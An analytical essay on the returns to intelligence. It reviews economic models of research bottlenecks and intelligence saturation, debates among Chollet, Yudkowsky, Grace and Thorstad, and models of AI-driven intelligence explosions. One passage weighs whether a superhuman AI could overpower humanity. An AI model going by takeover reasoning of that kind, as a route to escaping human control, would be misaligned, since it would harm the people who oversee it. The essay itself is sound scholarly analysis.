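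AI's main advantage in forecasting may be that it can lower the floor on error by using more information. Telling the Future reports that Preseen's system read Amharic election results for a question about Ethiopia and monitored Vatican newsletters for one about the Pope's travels. The writer, who works with Preseen, estimates that AI can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. He also doubts that AI is near its limit, because some of its failures are as simple as being unable to open certain web pages.

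If human forecasters are close to the irreducible error, AI scores should soon level off just above theirs, even as the AI systems keep improving. Scores that keep rising well past those of the best human teams would mean the limit was further away than Narayanan and Kapoor thought.

Even a small gain in accuracy can be very valuable to the person who has it. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. But this was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, so it is weak evidence of what a typical trader would gain. The profit also depended largely on being more accurate than other traders.

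### When reasoning has to wait for the world

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, popularised the phrase "marginal returns to intelligence" in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He compares intelligence to other inputs to production. A laboratory that has run out of data may gain little from another genius, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little from another pilot.

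Amodei lists several things that could limit what intelligence adds. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, so some experiments can't go faster. Particle physicists have many theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. Chaotic systems stay unpredictable. Laws and habits slow the use of new inventions, and physics makes some things impossible.

Intelligence can't speed up an experiment that takes a year, though it may make some experiments unnecessary. Suppose a project needs five year-long experiments in sequence, with a year of analysis before each, so that it takes ten years. Instant analysis would cut this to five years, and faster thinking couldn't shorten it further. But if a better scientist could also get the same answer from two well-chosen experiments, the project would take only two years.

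Amodei expects the second kind of gain to be large. He thinks that about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, drives more than half of the progress in biology, and that many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. As evidence, he points out that the same few people often make several major discoveries, and that biologists knew about CRISPR in bacteria in the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

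Both facts have other explanations. Early success brings money and staff, so it can lead to later success even among scientists of equal ability. The importance of CRISPR is obvious in hindsight, but biologists in the 1980s had thousands of other curiosities to investigate, most of which led nowhere.

### Jones's model of research

The economist Benjamin Jones (not the Garett Jones who studies national test scores) gave Amodei's question a mathematical form. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, treats research as a large number of tasks, each done by people or machines. Machines include microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI. The rate of progress is proportional to

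R = [average of rᶿ]^(1/θ)

where r is the output of each task and θ is the bottleneck parameter. If θ is 1, this is an ordinary average, and a huge output on one task makes up for a poor output on another. If θ is −1, it is a harmonic mean, which depends mostly on the lowest values. For example, if two tasks both have an output of 1 and one of them becomes infinitely productive, the ordinary average becomes infinite but the harmonic mean only rises from 1 to 2.

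A laboratory divides a fixed budget between the tasks to make progress as fast as possible. When θ is −1, the best division gives

progress = budget / (average of √c)²

up to a constant, where c is the cost of one unit of output on each task. Each task's share of the budget is equal to its share of the total of these square roots.

Jones assumes that machines account for a third of research spending. If they became infinitely good at what they already do, their costs would fall to zero and the average would shrink to two thirds. Progress would become (3/2)² = 2.25 times as fast. If infinitely good machines also took over 90% of the tasks people do, the average would shrink to a tenth of that two thirds, or one fifteenth of the original, and progress would be at most 15² = 225 times as fast.

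The table applies Jones's formula to less extreme improvements. It also uses his assumption that machines start with half of the tasks.

| Human tasks that machines take over | Machines as good as now | 10 times better | 100 times better | Infinitely good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 4.1 | 6.8 | 9 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 14 | 59 | 225 |

In the first row, making machines ten times better speeds up progress by 70%, and after another tenfold improvement almost no further gain is possible. Having machines take over more kinds of task speeds up progress much more. Jones concludes that even millions of artificial geniuses couldn't make progress ten times as fast if more than about half of human research tasks required something other than a computer.

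AI is also only one kind of machine. If it did half of the machine tasks and became infinitely good at them, while other machines, such as microscopes and particle accelerators, stayed the same, progress would be only 1.44 times as fast. Even that speedup could make a large difference over time. Jones calculates that raising productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6% a year, an increase of about this size, would make living standards roughly 50 times as high after 150 years, compared with about 15 times as high at 1.8%.

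All of these limits depend on θ:

| Bottleneck parameter θ | Limit with no human tasks taken over | Limit with 90% taken over |
|---|---|---|
| Minus infinity (the slowest task sets the pace) | 1.5 | 15 |
| −1 | 2.25 | 225 |
| −0.5 | 3.4 | 3,375 |
| 0 or more | None | None |

Jones takes the value of −1 from his earlier research with Mohammad Ahmadpoor on hundreds of scientific and technological fields. They estimated that θ was below zero in every field and about −1 in the median field. But they compared teams made up of different people, and a machine may not combine with a scientist the way a colleague does.

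He also argues from experience. Inverting a large matrix by hand would take him a lifetime and takes his computer a minute, yet economics hasn't progressed at anything like that rate. This is weaker evidence for bottlenecks than it seems, because even when bottlenecks are mild, speeding up a task can bring little benefit if the task is a small part of the work. If θ were 0, so that there was no limit at all, and matrix calculations made up 1% of research, making them a million times faster would speed up progress by only 15%.

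Jones's formula assumes that the list of tasks stays the same, which may be its most important assumption. In the example of the five experiments, the largest gain came from removing tasks from the list. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* similarly doubts that anyone can be confident that there is no way to speed up or avoid Amodei's limiting factors. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* also rejects the claim that AI progress faces strict "speed limits". But new tools can also add tasks to the list. Jones notes that computers transformed important tasks in particle physics, yet the share of research tasks that people do has stayed high.

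Other simplifications make the model too optimistic. Its results describe the initial jump in progress, which will fade if discoveries get harder to make as knowledge grows. Jones also expects a bottleneck in the wider economy, where rapid progress in software can't make up for slow progress in housing or health care.

Amodei and Jones disagree less than it appears from their numbers. Amodei bases his figure of a tenfold acceleration in biology on AI that plans and directs experiments while robots or people carry them out, so the AI would take over a large share of human tasks. In Jones's model, that share could be enough to produce a tenfold acceleration. They mainly disagree about how many tasks a system without a body can take over, which researchers could measure in each field.

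### Kording and Marinescu's saturation model

The neuroscientist Konrad Kording and the economist Ioana Marinescu applied similar reasoning to the whole economy. Their paper *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (2025) divides production into a physical part, which needs bodies or equipment, and an intelligence part, which people or AI can do remotely. In *Intelligence saturation*, Kording gives the example of a baseball player. Better predictions help him reach more balls, but even an infinitely intelligent player would miss some because his arms and legs can only move so fast.

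If P is physical output and I is intelligence output, total output is

Y = [τPʳ + (1 − τ)Iʳ]^(1/r)

where τ is the weight on physical output. The exponent r plays the same part as θ in Jones's model. When r is negative, the two kinds of output are complements, and total output approaches a ceiling of τ^(1/r) × P as intelligence grows. When r is positive, they are substitutes and there is no ceiling.

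Kording and Marinescu set r to about −0.67 and τ to 0.2 in their main case, and they also try an r of 0.25. In the table, every input starts at one unit and only intelligence increases.

| Intelligence output | Total output, r = −0.67 | Total output, r = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 4.4 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 8.7 | 56 |
| 1,000 | 10.5 | 487 |
| Unlimited | 11.2 | Unlimited |

Returns diminish in both columns, since a hundredfold increase in intelligence always raises output less than a hundredfold. But in the first column, further increases in intelligence add almost nothing, while in the second, another tenfold increase still makes the economy several times larger. Whether growth is "significant but bounded" or "explosive" therefore depends on the sign of r.

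Nobody has measured r, which Kording calls the key parameter. He and Marinescu borrowed their value from estimates of how easily American manufacturers can substitute equipment for labour, reasoning that equipment resembles physical input and labour resembles intelligence. The analogy is loose because factory workers also provide muscle and dexterity. The height of the ceiling is even less certain, because they chose τ for illustration. A τ of 0.35 would lower the ceiling in the table from 11.2 to 4.8, and a τ of 0.1 would raise it to 32.

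The evidence cited for saturation includes the Swedish plateau in ability among top earners and the future Nobel Prize winners whom Terman rejected, but both have other explanations. It also includes research showing that the output of new ideas per researcher has fallen for decades. This decline is good evidence that discoveries are getting harder to make or that adding researchers brings less and less, but it doesn't show what would happen if the researchers were cleverer.

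The ceiling also assumes that physical output, P, stays fixed. If P doubles, the ceiling doubles. A reader of Kording's article objected that robots may be limited mainly by a lack of intelligence, not of hardware. If so, better AI would soon increase physical output too. Kording and Marinescu reply in part that robots have become cheaper much more slowly than AI, and that some tasks will probably remain too expensive or too heavily regulated to automate. If robots did take over most physical work, the two sectors would instead be divided into tasks that still needed people and tasks that machines could do. The ceiling would then depend on how much of the economy still needed people.

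## What the evidence implies for artificial systems

Some sceptics go further than Kording and Marinescu and argue that intelligence itself adds little beyond roughly the human level, even where physical work doesn't limit it. In its simplest form, the argument is that returns to ability flatten among the ablest people, a superhuman AI system would be further along the same scale, and the curve stays flat there, so the system would achieve little more than the cleverest people do.

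The human evidence doesn't show that returns to intelligence flatten in general. Average earnings among Finnish men keep rising into the top 1% of ability. Even within the top 1%, doctorates and patents become more common as ability rises. The clearest flattening is in the number of children Swedish men have, which is a poor guide to what a machine could do. But some arguments for doubting the value of greater machine intelligence don't depend on a plateau among people.

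### Chollet's two arguments

The AI researcher François Chollet, who designs tests of machine intelligence, argued in a 2017 essay that people's surroundings limit what they can do with their intelligence. If problem-solving ability depended mainly on the brain, he reasoned, people with exceptionally high IQs would have exceptional power over the world, and they don't. A brilliant child born 10,000 years ago had no books and few problems on which to use her ability. Chollet expected an AI with a superhuman brain, placed in a human body in the modern world, to do no better than a clever person.

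Yudkowsky answered Chollet in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he works. He accepts that nobody can solve problems independently of an environment. But he argues that the lives of geniuses can't show what a brain 100 times the normal size, or one that ran a million times faster, would achieve, because no genius has had one.

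In March 2026 Chollet gave a different reason for doubt, in posts that the economics writer Noah Smith quotes on his blog Noahpinion. Chollet thinks of intelligence as a conversion ratio, meaning how much a system gets out of the information it has, and such a ratio has a best possible value. He compares improving it to making a ball rounder, which soon stops making much difference, rather than to making a tower taller, which can always continue. He thinks clever people are not quite at the limit.

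An example from Yudkowsky's reply shows how such a limit works. A coin lands heads 73% of the time, but the forecaster doesn't know this. After M heads and N tails, a simple formula called Laplace's rule puts the chance of heads on the next flip at

(M + 1)/(M + N + 2)

The table gives the rule's expected Brier score, on which lower is better, and the best score that anyone could expect.

| Flips seen so far | Laplace's rule | Best possible |
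|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.197 |
| 10 | 0.212 | 0.197 |
| 100 | 0.199 | 0.197 |
| 1,000 | 0.197 | 0.197 |

Chollet is right in this case, because after 100 flips the rule is within about 1% of the limit, and even an infinitely intelligent forecaster could hardly improve on it.

Now suppose the sequence is heads, tails, tails, repeated indefinitely. Laplace's rule converges to a one-in-three chance of heads and a score of about 0.22. Anyone who notices the pattern can predict every flip and score close to zero, but someone who believed the flips were random would think 0.22 was the best possible score here too.

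Every prediction problem therefore has a limit, but forecasters can't tell how close they are to it unless they know what patterns the data contain. Smith thinks many patterns may be too complicated for a person to grasp but regular enough for a machine to use. Linguists spent decades looking for simple laws of human communication with little success, and then language models learned to write fluently without anyone finding such laws.

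Smith also suggests that people may be near the limit of ability at some tasks and far from it at others. The mathematician Terence Tao seems superhuman when he talks about mathematics, but would probably sound like any thoughtful person when recommending a restaurant. If so, AI could far surpass people at mathematics without ever becoming much better at everyday conversation.

### Speed, copies and memory

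Chollet accepts that machines will also have greater speed, unlimited working memory and perfect recall, though he thinks people can get most of these benefits from tools. These advantages make it hard to place a machine on the same scale as people. A system that thinks as well as an average engineer but 1,000 times faster has no obvious IQ. An IQ of 250 has no agreed meaning either, because IQ only ranks people against each other. That score is ten standard deviations above the mean, which only about one person in 10²³ would reach on a bell curve, and about 10¹¹ people have ever lived.

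Smith describes three ways AI could greatly raise productivity without being much cleverer than a person. One is copying, since a company can run more AI systems by building more data centres, while the number of human minds depends on birth rates.

AI could also collect practical knowledge that no one person has. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors so smooth that if one were as big as Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. Nobody there could write down exactly how to make them, because different employees know different small tricks. Smith imagines AI learning such tricks from cameras and sensors throughout a factory, then suggesting improvements. The third way is for AI to use the complicated patterns that people can't grasp.

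Copying requires the fewest new assumptions, since the same software can already run on many chips. Under the factory proposal, someone still has to collect the data, and each suggested improvement takes time to test. Using patterns that nobody else can find is close to what most people mean by being more intelligent, even if a larger memory makes it possible. Smith and Chollet disagree both about what to call intelligence and about whether groups of people with ordinary computers could find the same patterns. Smith doubts they could, because each person has to simplify an idea before explaining it to the next.

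Even Yudkowsky thinks speed has diminishing returns. He guesses that making AI researchers think 1,000 times faster, without speeding up their computers, might make progress 50 times as fast. That would still be an enormous change, but nobody has measured the effect.

### One mind against a society

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts lists reasons to doubt that advanced AI would overpower humanity. One is that people owe their power mostly to society. In her example, Alice, a Stone Age genius, may spend all day getting a pot of water, while Bob, an ordinary American of today, can order drinks from other continents. Geniuses also live much like everyone else in their own society. Grace cites estimates that someone with an IQ of 130 earns roughly $6,000 to $18,500 more a year than someone of average IQ.

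A machine slightly cleverer than any person therefore shouldn't be able to build weapons slightly better than any country's. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about 100,000 people several years, even though the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann took part.

This is a good objection to drawing conclusions about a whole civilisation from a comparison of one machine with one person, but a weaker objection to expecting large effects from AI, because a developer can run many copies and train each on much of what people have written. Grace thinks AI will probably be better than people at absorbing knowledge and coordinating, and she treats the total amount of new mental labour as an open question. The income gap is also a poor measure of how much intelligence benefits other people. A scientist's salary doesn't include most of the value of her discoveries, just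 as a bird that finds food in a flock eats only part of it.

Grace also points out that "human level" rises as people get better tools. An AI artist of 2022 would have been far faster than a human artist of 2015, but hardly faster than a human artist of 2022 who used AI. AI's advantage over people could therefore stay small even as AI improves. That would limit how much power a machine could take from people, but not how much the two could produce together.

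### Extending the curve beyond people

Suppose a machine could be ten or 20 SDs above the human average in ability. Even excellent human data would be a poor guide to how well it would do. In a study of 12,000 people, for example, an outcome might rise by 0.3 SD for each SD of ability, with no detectable curvature. The margin of error on the quadratic gradient would be about ±0.025. The table extends the straight line and the two most curved possibilities within that margin.

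| Ability, in SDs above the mean | Outcome if slightly concave | If straight | If slightly convex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 1.75 | 3.0 | 4.25 |
| 20 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 11.0 |

The three curves are almost the same for people two SDs above the mean. At 20 SDs, the convex curve predicts 11 times as much as the concave curve, which peaks at 12 SDs and then declines. These figures also depend on a squared term describing the curve correctly far outside the data, and there is no reason to believe it does.

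Yudkowsky objects to this kind of extrapolation because people have very similar brains. If a new mental ability needed ten genes, each carried by half the population, only about one person in 1,000 would have all ten, so natural selection could hardly favour the combination. He concludes that complex abilities must be shared by the whole species and that geniuses differ from other people only in smaller ways. Their achievements therefore show what small changes to one brain design can do.

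His best example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Within three days it played far better than any person, although it had never seen a human game. No person could work out all of Go strategy alone and then beat the masters. So the best human performance isn't always close to the best possible.

Grace doubts that the range of human ability is so narrow. In chess, the best and worst players differ by about 2,000 rating points, while rough guesses put an amateur 400 to 2,800 points above someone who moves at random. On those figures, the human range covers about 40% to 80% of the distance from random moves to a champion. Computers took decades to pass through that range, reaching amateur level in the 1950s but not beating the world champion until 1997.

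Grace and Yudkowsky could both be right, because Grace compares levels of skill and Yudkowsky compares brains. Much of the gap between a beginner and a champion comes from practice. Both arguments also rely on games with fixed rules, in which a program can get unlimited experience by playing itself. A program can't quickly run thousands of practice elections, so AlphaGo Zero shows that people can be far from the limit, but not how far they are from it in politics or medicine.

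Evolution can't fill the gap in the evidence either, because the point at which natural selection stops increasing cognitive ability depends on the demands that ability places on an animal. Machines aren't limited by a birth canal or food supply, but greater ability places other demands on them, which could rise just as steeply.

Returns to intelligence also probably don't follow a single curve. Grace thinks products such as forks have little room for improvement, since they may already be 95% as good as they can be. Arithmetic had a lot of room, because people can hold only a few digits in their heads. She guesses that many important tasks leave plenty of room, but she knows of no measurement that would settle the question.

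### From apes to people

People who expect enormous gains from superhuman AI often extrapolate from apes. Yudkowsky asks why the argument that superhuman intelligence would bring little doesn't also apply to chimpanzees. Even the smartest chimpanzees don't build rockets, so a chimpanzee that studied only its own species might conclude that greater intelligence brings only a little more fruit. That conclusion would miss what human intelligence has made possible, such as walking on the Moon.

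The large gain from apes to people shows that returns to intelligence that look flat within one species don't have to stay flat beyond it. But one large gain can't show how large the next will be, because a straight line, a steepening curve and a single jump followed by a plateau can all fit the two points for apes and people.

There is some reason to suspect a jump. Grace, like supporters of the cultural account, suggests it may have come from better communication. AI systems already learn from human writing, so they can't gain by acquiring culture for the first time. If some other mental advance caused the jump, AI developers may already have found it or be decades away from it.

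The comparison is also selective, because people came to dominate the planet and so are the species in which a large return to intelligence would be most visible. Elephants are far more intelligent than gnats, but Grace notes that they don't rule over gnats or obviously control their environment any better.

Yudkowsky could reply that a machine needn't repeat the jump from apes to people to be dangerous or useful, and that much smaller gains in ability might be enough. That is true, but his argument would then need evidence about those smaller gains, which the history of apes can't provide.

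### More ability, modest effects so far

AI systems can now do things that few people expected them to do by 2026, but their economic effects are still modest. Smith reports that an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open for 87 years. He finds decent but not extraordinary productivity growth in the United States, and no significant disruption to employment. For example, there are slightly more long-distance truck drivers than a decade ago.

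He quotes two writers who explain this differently. Ruxandra Teslo blames bottlenecks such as governance for delaying the benefits. Clifford Sosin thinks the benefits are limited because reasoning can't produce new facts. Reasoning works best in fields such as coding and mathematics, where a machine can check its answers, and Sosin thinks most important problems can't be checked this way.

Economic totals aren't enough to distinguish these explanations, because AI could raise output by about 5% in at least three ways. A tenth of workers could use it and each produce 50% more. Everyone could use it and produce 5% more. Or everyone could use it to do a tenth of their work twice as fast, while the rest takes as long as before.

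| Reason for the small effect | Gain now | If everyone used today's AI | If everyone used far better AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow adoption | 5% | 50% | Could be much more than 50% |
| Low returns to ability | 5% | 5% | Little more than 5% |
| AI helps with only a tenth of the work | 5% | 5% | At most 11%, unless it takes over other tasks |

To separate the effect of better models from the effect of wider adoption, researchers need to follow the same users as they move from one AI model to a better one. If these users' output rises with each move, greater ability is still adding value. If their output stays flat while total output rises, most of the gain comes from more people using AI.

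Even this test has problems. The first people to use AI may be those with the most to gain, so assuming that the whole workforce would gain as much could overstate its eventual effect. Firms may also need years to reorganise before a better model helps them. Some of AI's achievements also barely affect national output. Disproving an old conjecture, for example, may be very valuable to mathematicians but add nothing to this year's production.

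### What further ability costs

AI developers have to pay for more ability, whatever it is worth. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that computing power brings steeply diminishing returns. He cites research on chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling. In all five, computing power grew exponentially while performance rose at most linearly. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33 million-fold, from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but he thinks few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

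The choice of unit matters here, as it does with income. Each gain of 400 Elo points multiplies a chess player's expected odds against the same opponent by ten, so linear growth in Elo is exponential growth in those odds. Task length is another possible unit. Suppose an AI system has the same chance of a fatal mistake at every step.

| Success rate per step | Steps it can complete half the time |
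|---|---|
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.5% | 138 |
| 99.75% | 277 |
| 99.875% | 554 |

Each row adds half as much to the success rate as the row before, and each doubles the length of the task.

Thorstad wrote that nobody had supplied a plausible measure of AI performance that showed consistent exponential growth. One candidate now comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It estimates the length of task that a system completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, this length doubled about every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, and about every 131 days from 2023. METR's tasks come from software and research, so the measure may not describe AI in general.

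But whatever unit is used to measure progress, developers will eventually run short of money or electricity if each step up takes ten times as much computing power as the last. Tadepalli uses an estimate that only 46% of the growth in task length came from better software and the rest from more computing power. It therefore matters whether AI can find the software improvements itself.

### Whether AI can speed up its own improvement

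In an intelligence explosion, AI improves AI research, which produces better AI, which improves the research further. Whether this happens is a separate question from how useful intelligence is outside AI research. AI could become very good at improving itself while hospitals and building sites changed slowly, or it could stop improving soon and still transform the economy as people learned to use it.

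The philosopher David Chalmers supports the idea of an intelligence explosion by arguing that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He calls this the proportionality thesis and, as evidence, compares Alan Turing with an average person. He says a fairly small advantage in ability enabled Turing to design a computer, when an average person would have designed nothing important.

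Thorstad objects that Turing worked at the start of the field, when many discoveries were easy, so his success can't show that gains will continue through many rounds of improvement. Thorstad also argues that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer, so intelligence and design ability aren't the same thing.

Thorstad also expects research to get harder. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion inflation-adjusted dollars spent on research. By the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the research needed to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip grew about eighteenfold. Rapid growth can also stop without much warning. A 1960 model that fitted past population growth well predicted an infinite population by 2026.

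But harder research doesn't by itself rule out an explosion, because better AI also means more AI researchers. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes a common model of this. If A is how efficiently AI uses computing power, and the amount of computing power is fixed, the speed of improvement is proportional to

A^(1 + λ − β)

Here β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. λ measures how much extra progress comes from extra researchers, and is at most 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work.

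If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, the exponent is 1.2. Doubling A then makes improvement 2.3 times as fast in absolute terms, so the percentage growth rate rises by 15%. Each doubling takes less time than the last, and in the equation A reaches infinity at a definite date. If β is 0.9 instead, doubling A makes improvement only 1.7 times as fast, the percentage growth rate falls by 13%, and there is no explosion. Research has diminishing returns in both cases. An explosion requires λ to be larger than β, and Thorstad's examples show only that β is above zero.

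Ord doubts that anything will reach infinity, and he thinks even the equation's singularity is harder to achieve than it looks. AI can't improve continuously, because someone has to design, train and test each new version, which takes what he calls the generation time. In an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI takes two years to double its speed. At twice the speed, it needs only one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

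If no round can take less than three months, AI is 16 times as fast after three years and nine months. From then on, its speed doubles every three months. It grows 16-fold every year but never becomes infinite. Ord proves that a singularity requires the generation time to shrink towards zero quickly enough, however large the gain from each round. If the generation time doesn't shrink that way, growth can still be faster than exponential, provided each round multiplies ability by more than the last. He considers this kind of growth the more likely outcome of a strong feedback loop.

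He also notes that A in these models usually stands for efficiency. The models describe what he calls an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion, in which the same computers run more and more AI researchers that are no more intelligent than before. AI developers could choose to increase intelligence as well, so he treats the result as something like a minimum. But these models can't show whether returns to higher intelligence diminish, because they hold intelligence constant.

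### Efficiency and capability together

Tadepalli objects to treating many weak researchers as equal to one strong one. He argues that no number of first-year students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led work on OpenAI's first GPT models. His model therefore separates capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do at all) from efficiency (how much it gets done on those tasks with a given amount of computing power).

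Improving only AI's efficiency or only its capability isn't enough. If AI becomes extremely efficient but can do only half the tasks, the people doing the rest become the bottleneck. With the value Tadepalli uses for how easily tasks can replace one another, unlimited AI labour would then make research at most about six times as productive. If AI could do 90% of the tasks, the limit would be about 370 times. Benjamin Jones's model has similar limits, but in Tadepalli's the limit keeps rising as AI learns to do more. If only capability improves, a fixed amount of computing power has to cover more and more tasks, and research slows down for lack of AI workers.

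An explosion therefore needs both returns to be above one. The return on efficiency is the number of times efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. The return on capability is the number of times the limit set by human tasks doubles. Tadepalli estimates both from recent progress:

| | Best estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Return on efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Return on capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |

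By the best estimates, each doubling of research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely above the threshold of two times needed to produce the next doubling of effort. The estimate for capability is much further above the threshold, but the ranges for both include values below it. When Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, an explosion occurred in 49% of cases. He says this is not the probability of an explosion, because the data are too poor for that and come from past AI development. The growth rate of efficiency is the most important input, and knowing it exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome.

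The capability estimate depends on a long chain of assumptions. Tadepalli uses 96 tasks from METR to estimate how research time is divided between short and long tasks, and assumes that the same pattern holds for much longer ones. He also assumes that an AI system can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it. Real research includes short tasks that AI fails at, such as deciding which of two vague ideas is worth pursuing. If AI continues to fail at them, people could remain a bottleneck long after it can finish month-long programming projects.

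Tadepalli reports that a 2026 paper by Cunningham and colleagues also separates capability from efficiency. They measure directly how much one quantity responds to another, rather than deriving this from a model of research tasks. Their approach needs fewer assumptions, but Tadepalli argues that his own makes better use of historical data.

The efficiency estimate has a different weakness. Tadepalli measures research effort by the growth in staff at AI companies, which was about 2.3-fold a year. Those companies' computing power for experiments also grew, and some of the efficiency gains may have come from that. If so, the return would be lower in an explosion with fixed computing power, and a reduction of only 7% would take it below one. His model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and for training new systems, so it can't show how large the reduction would be.
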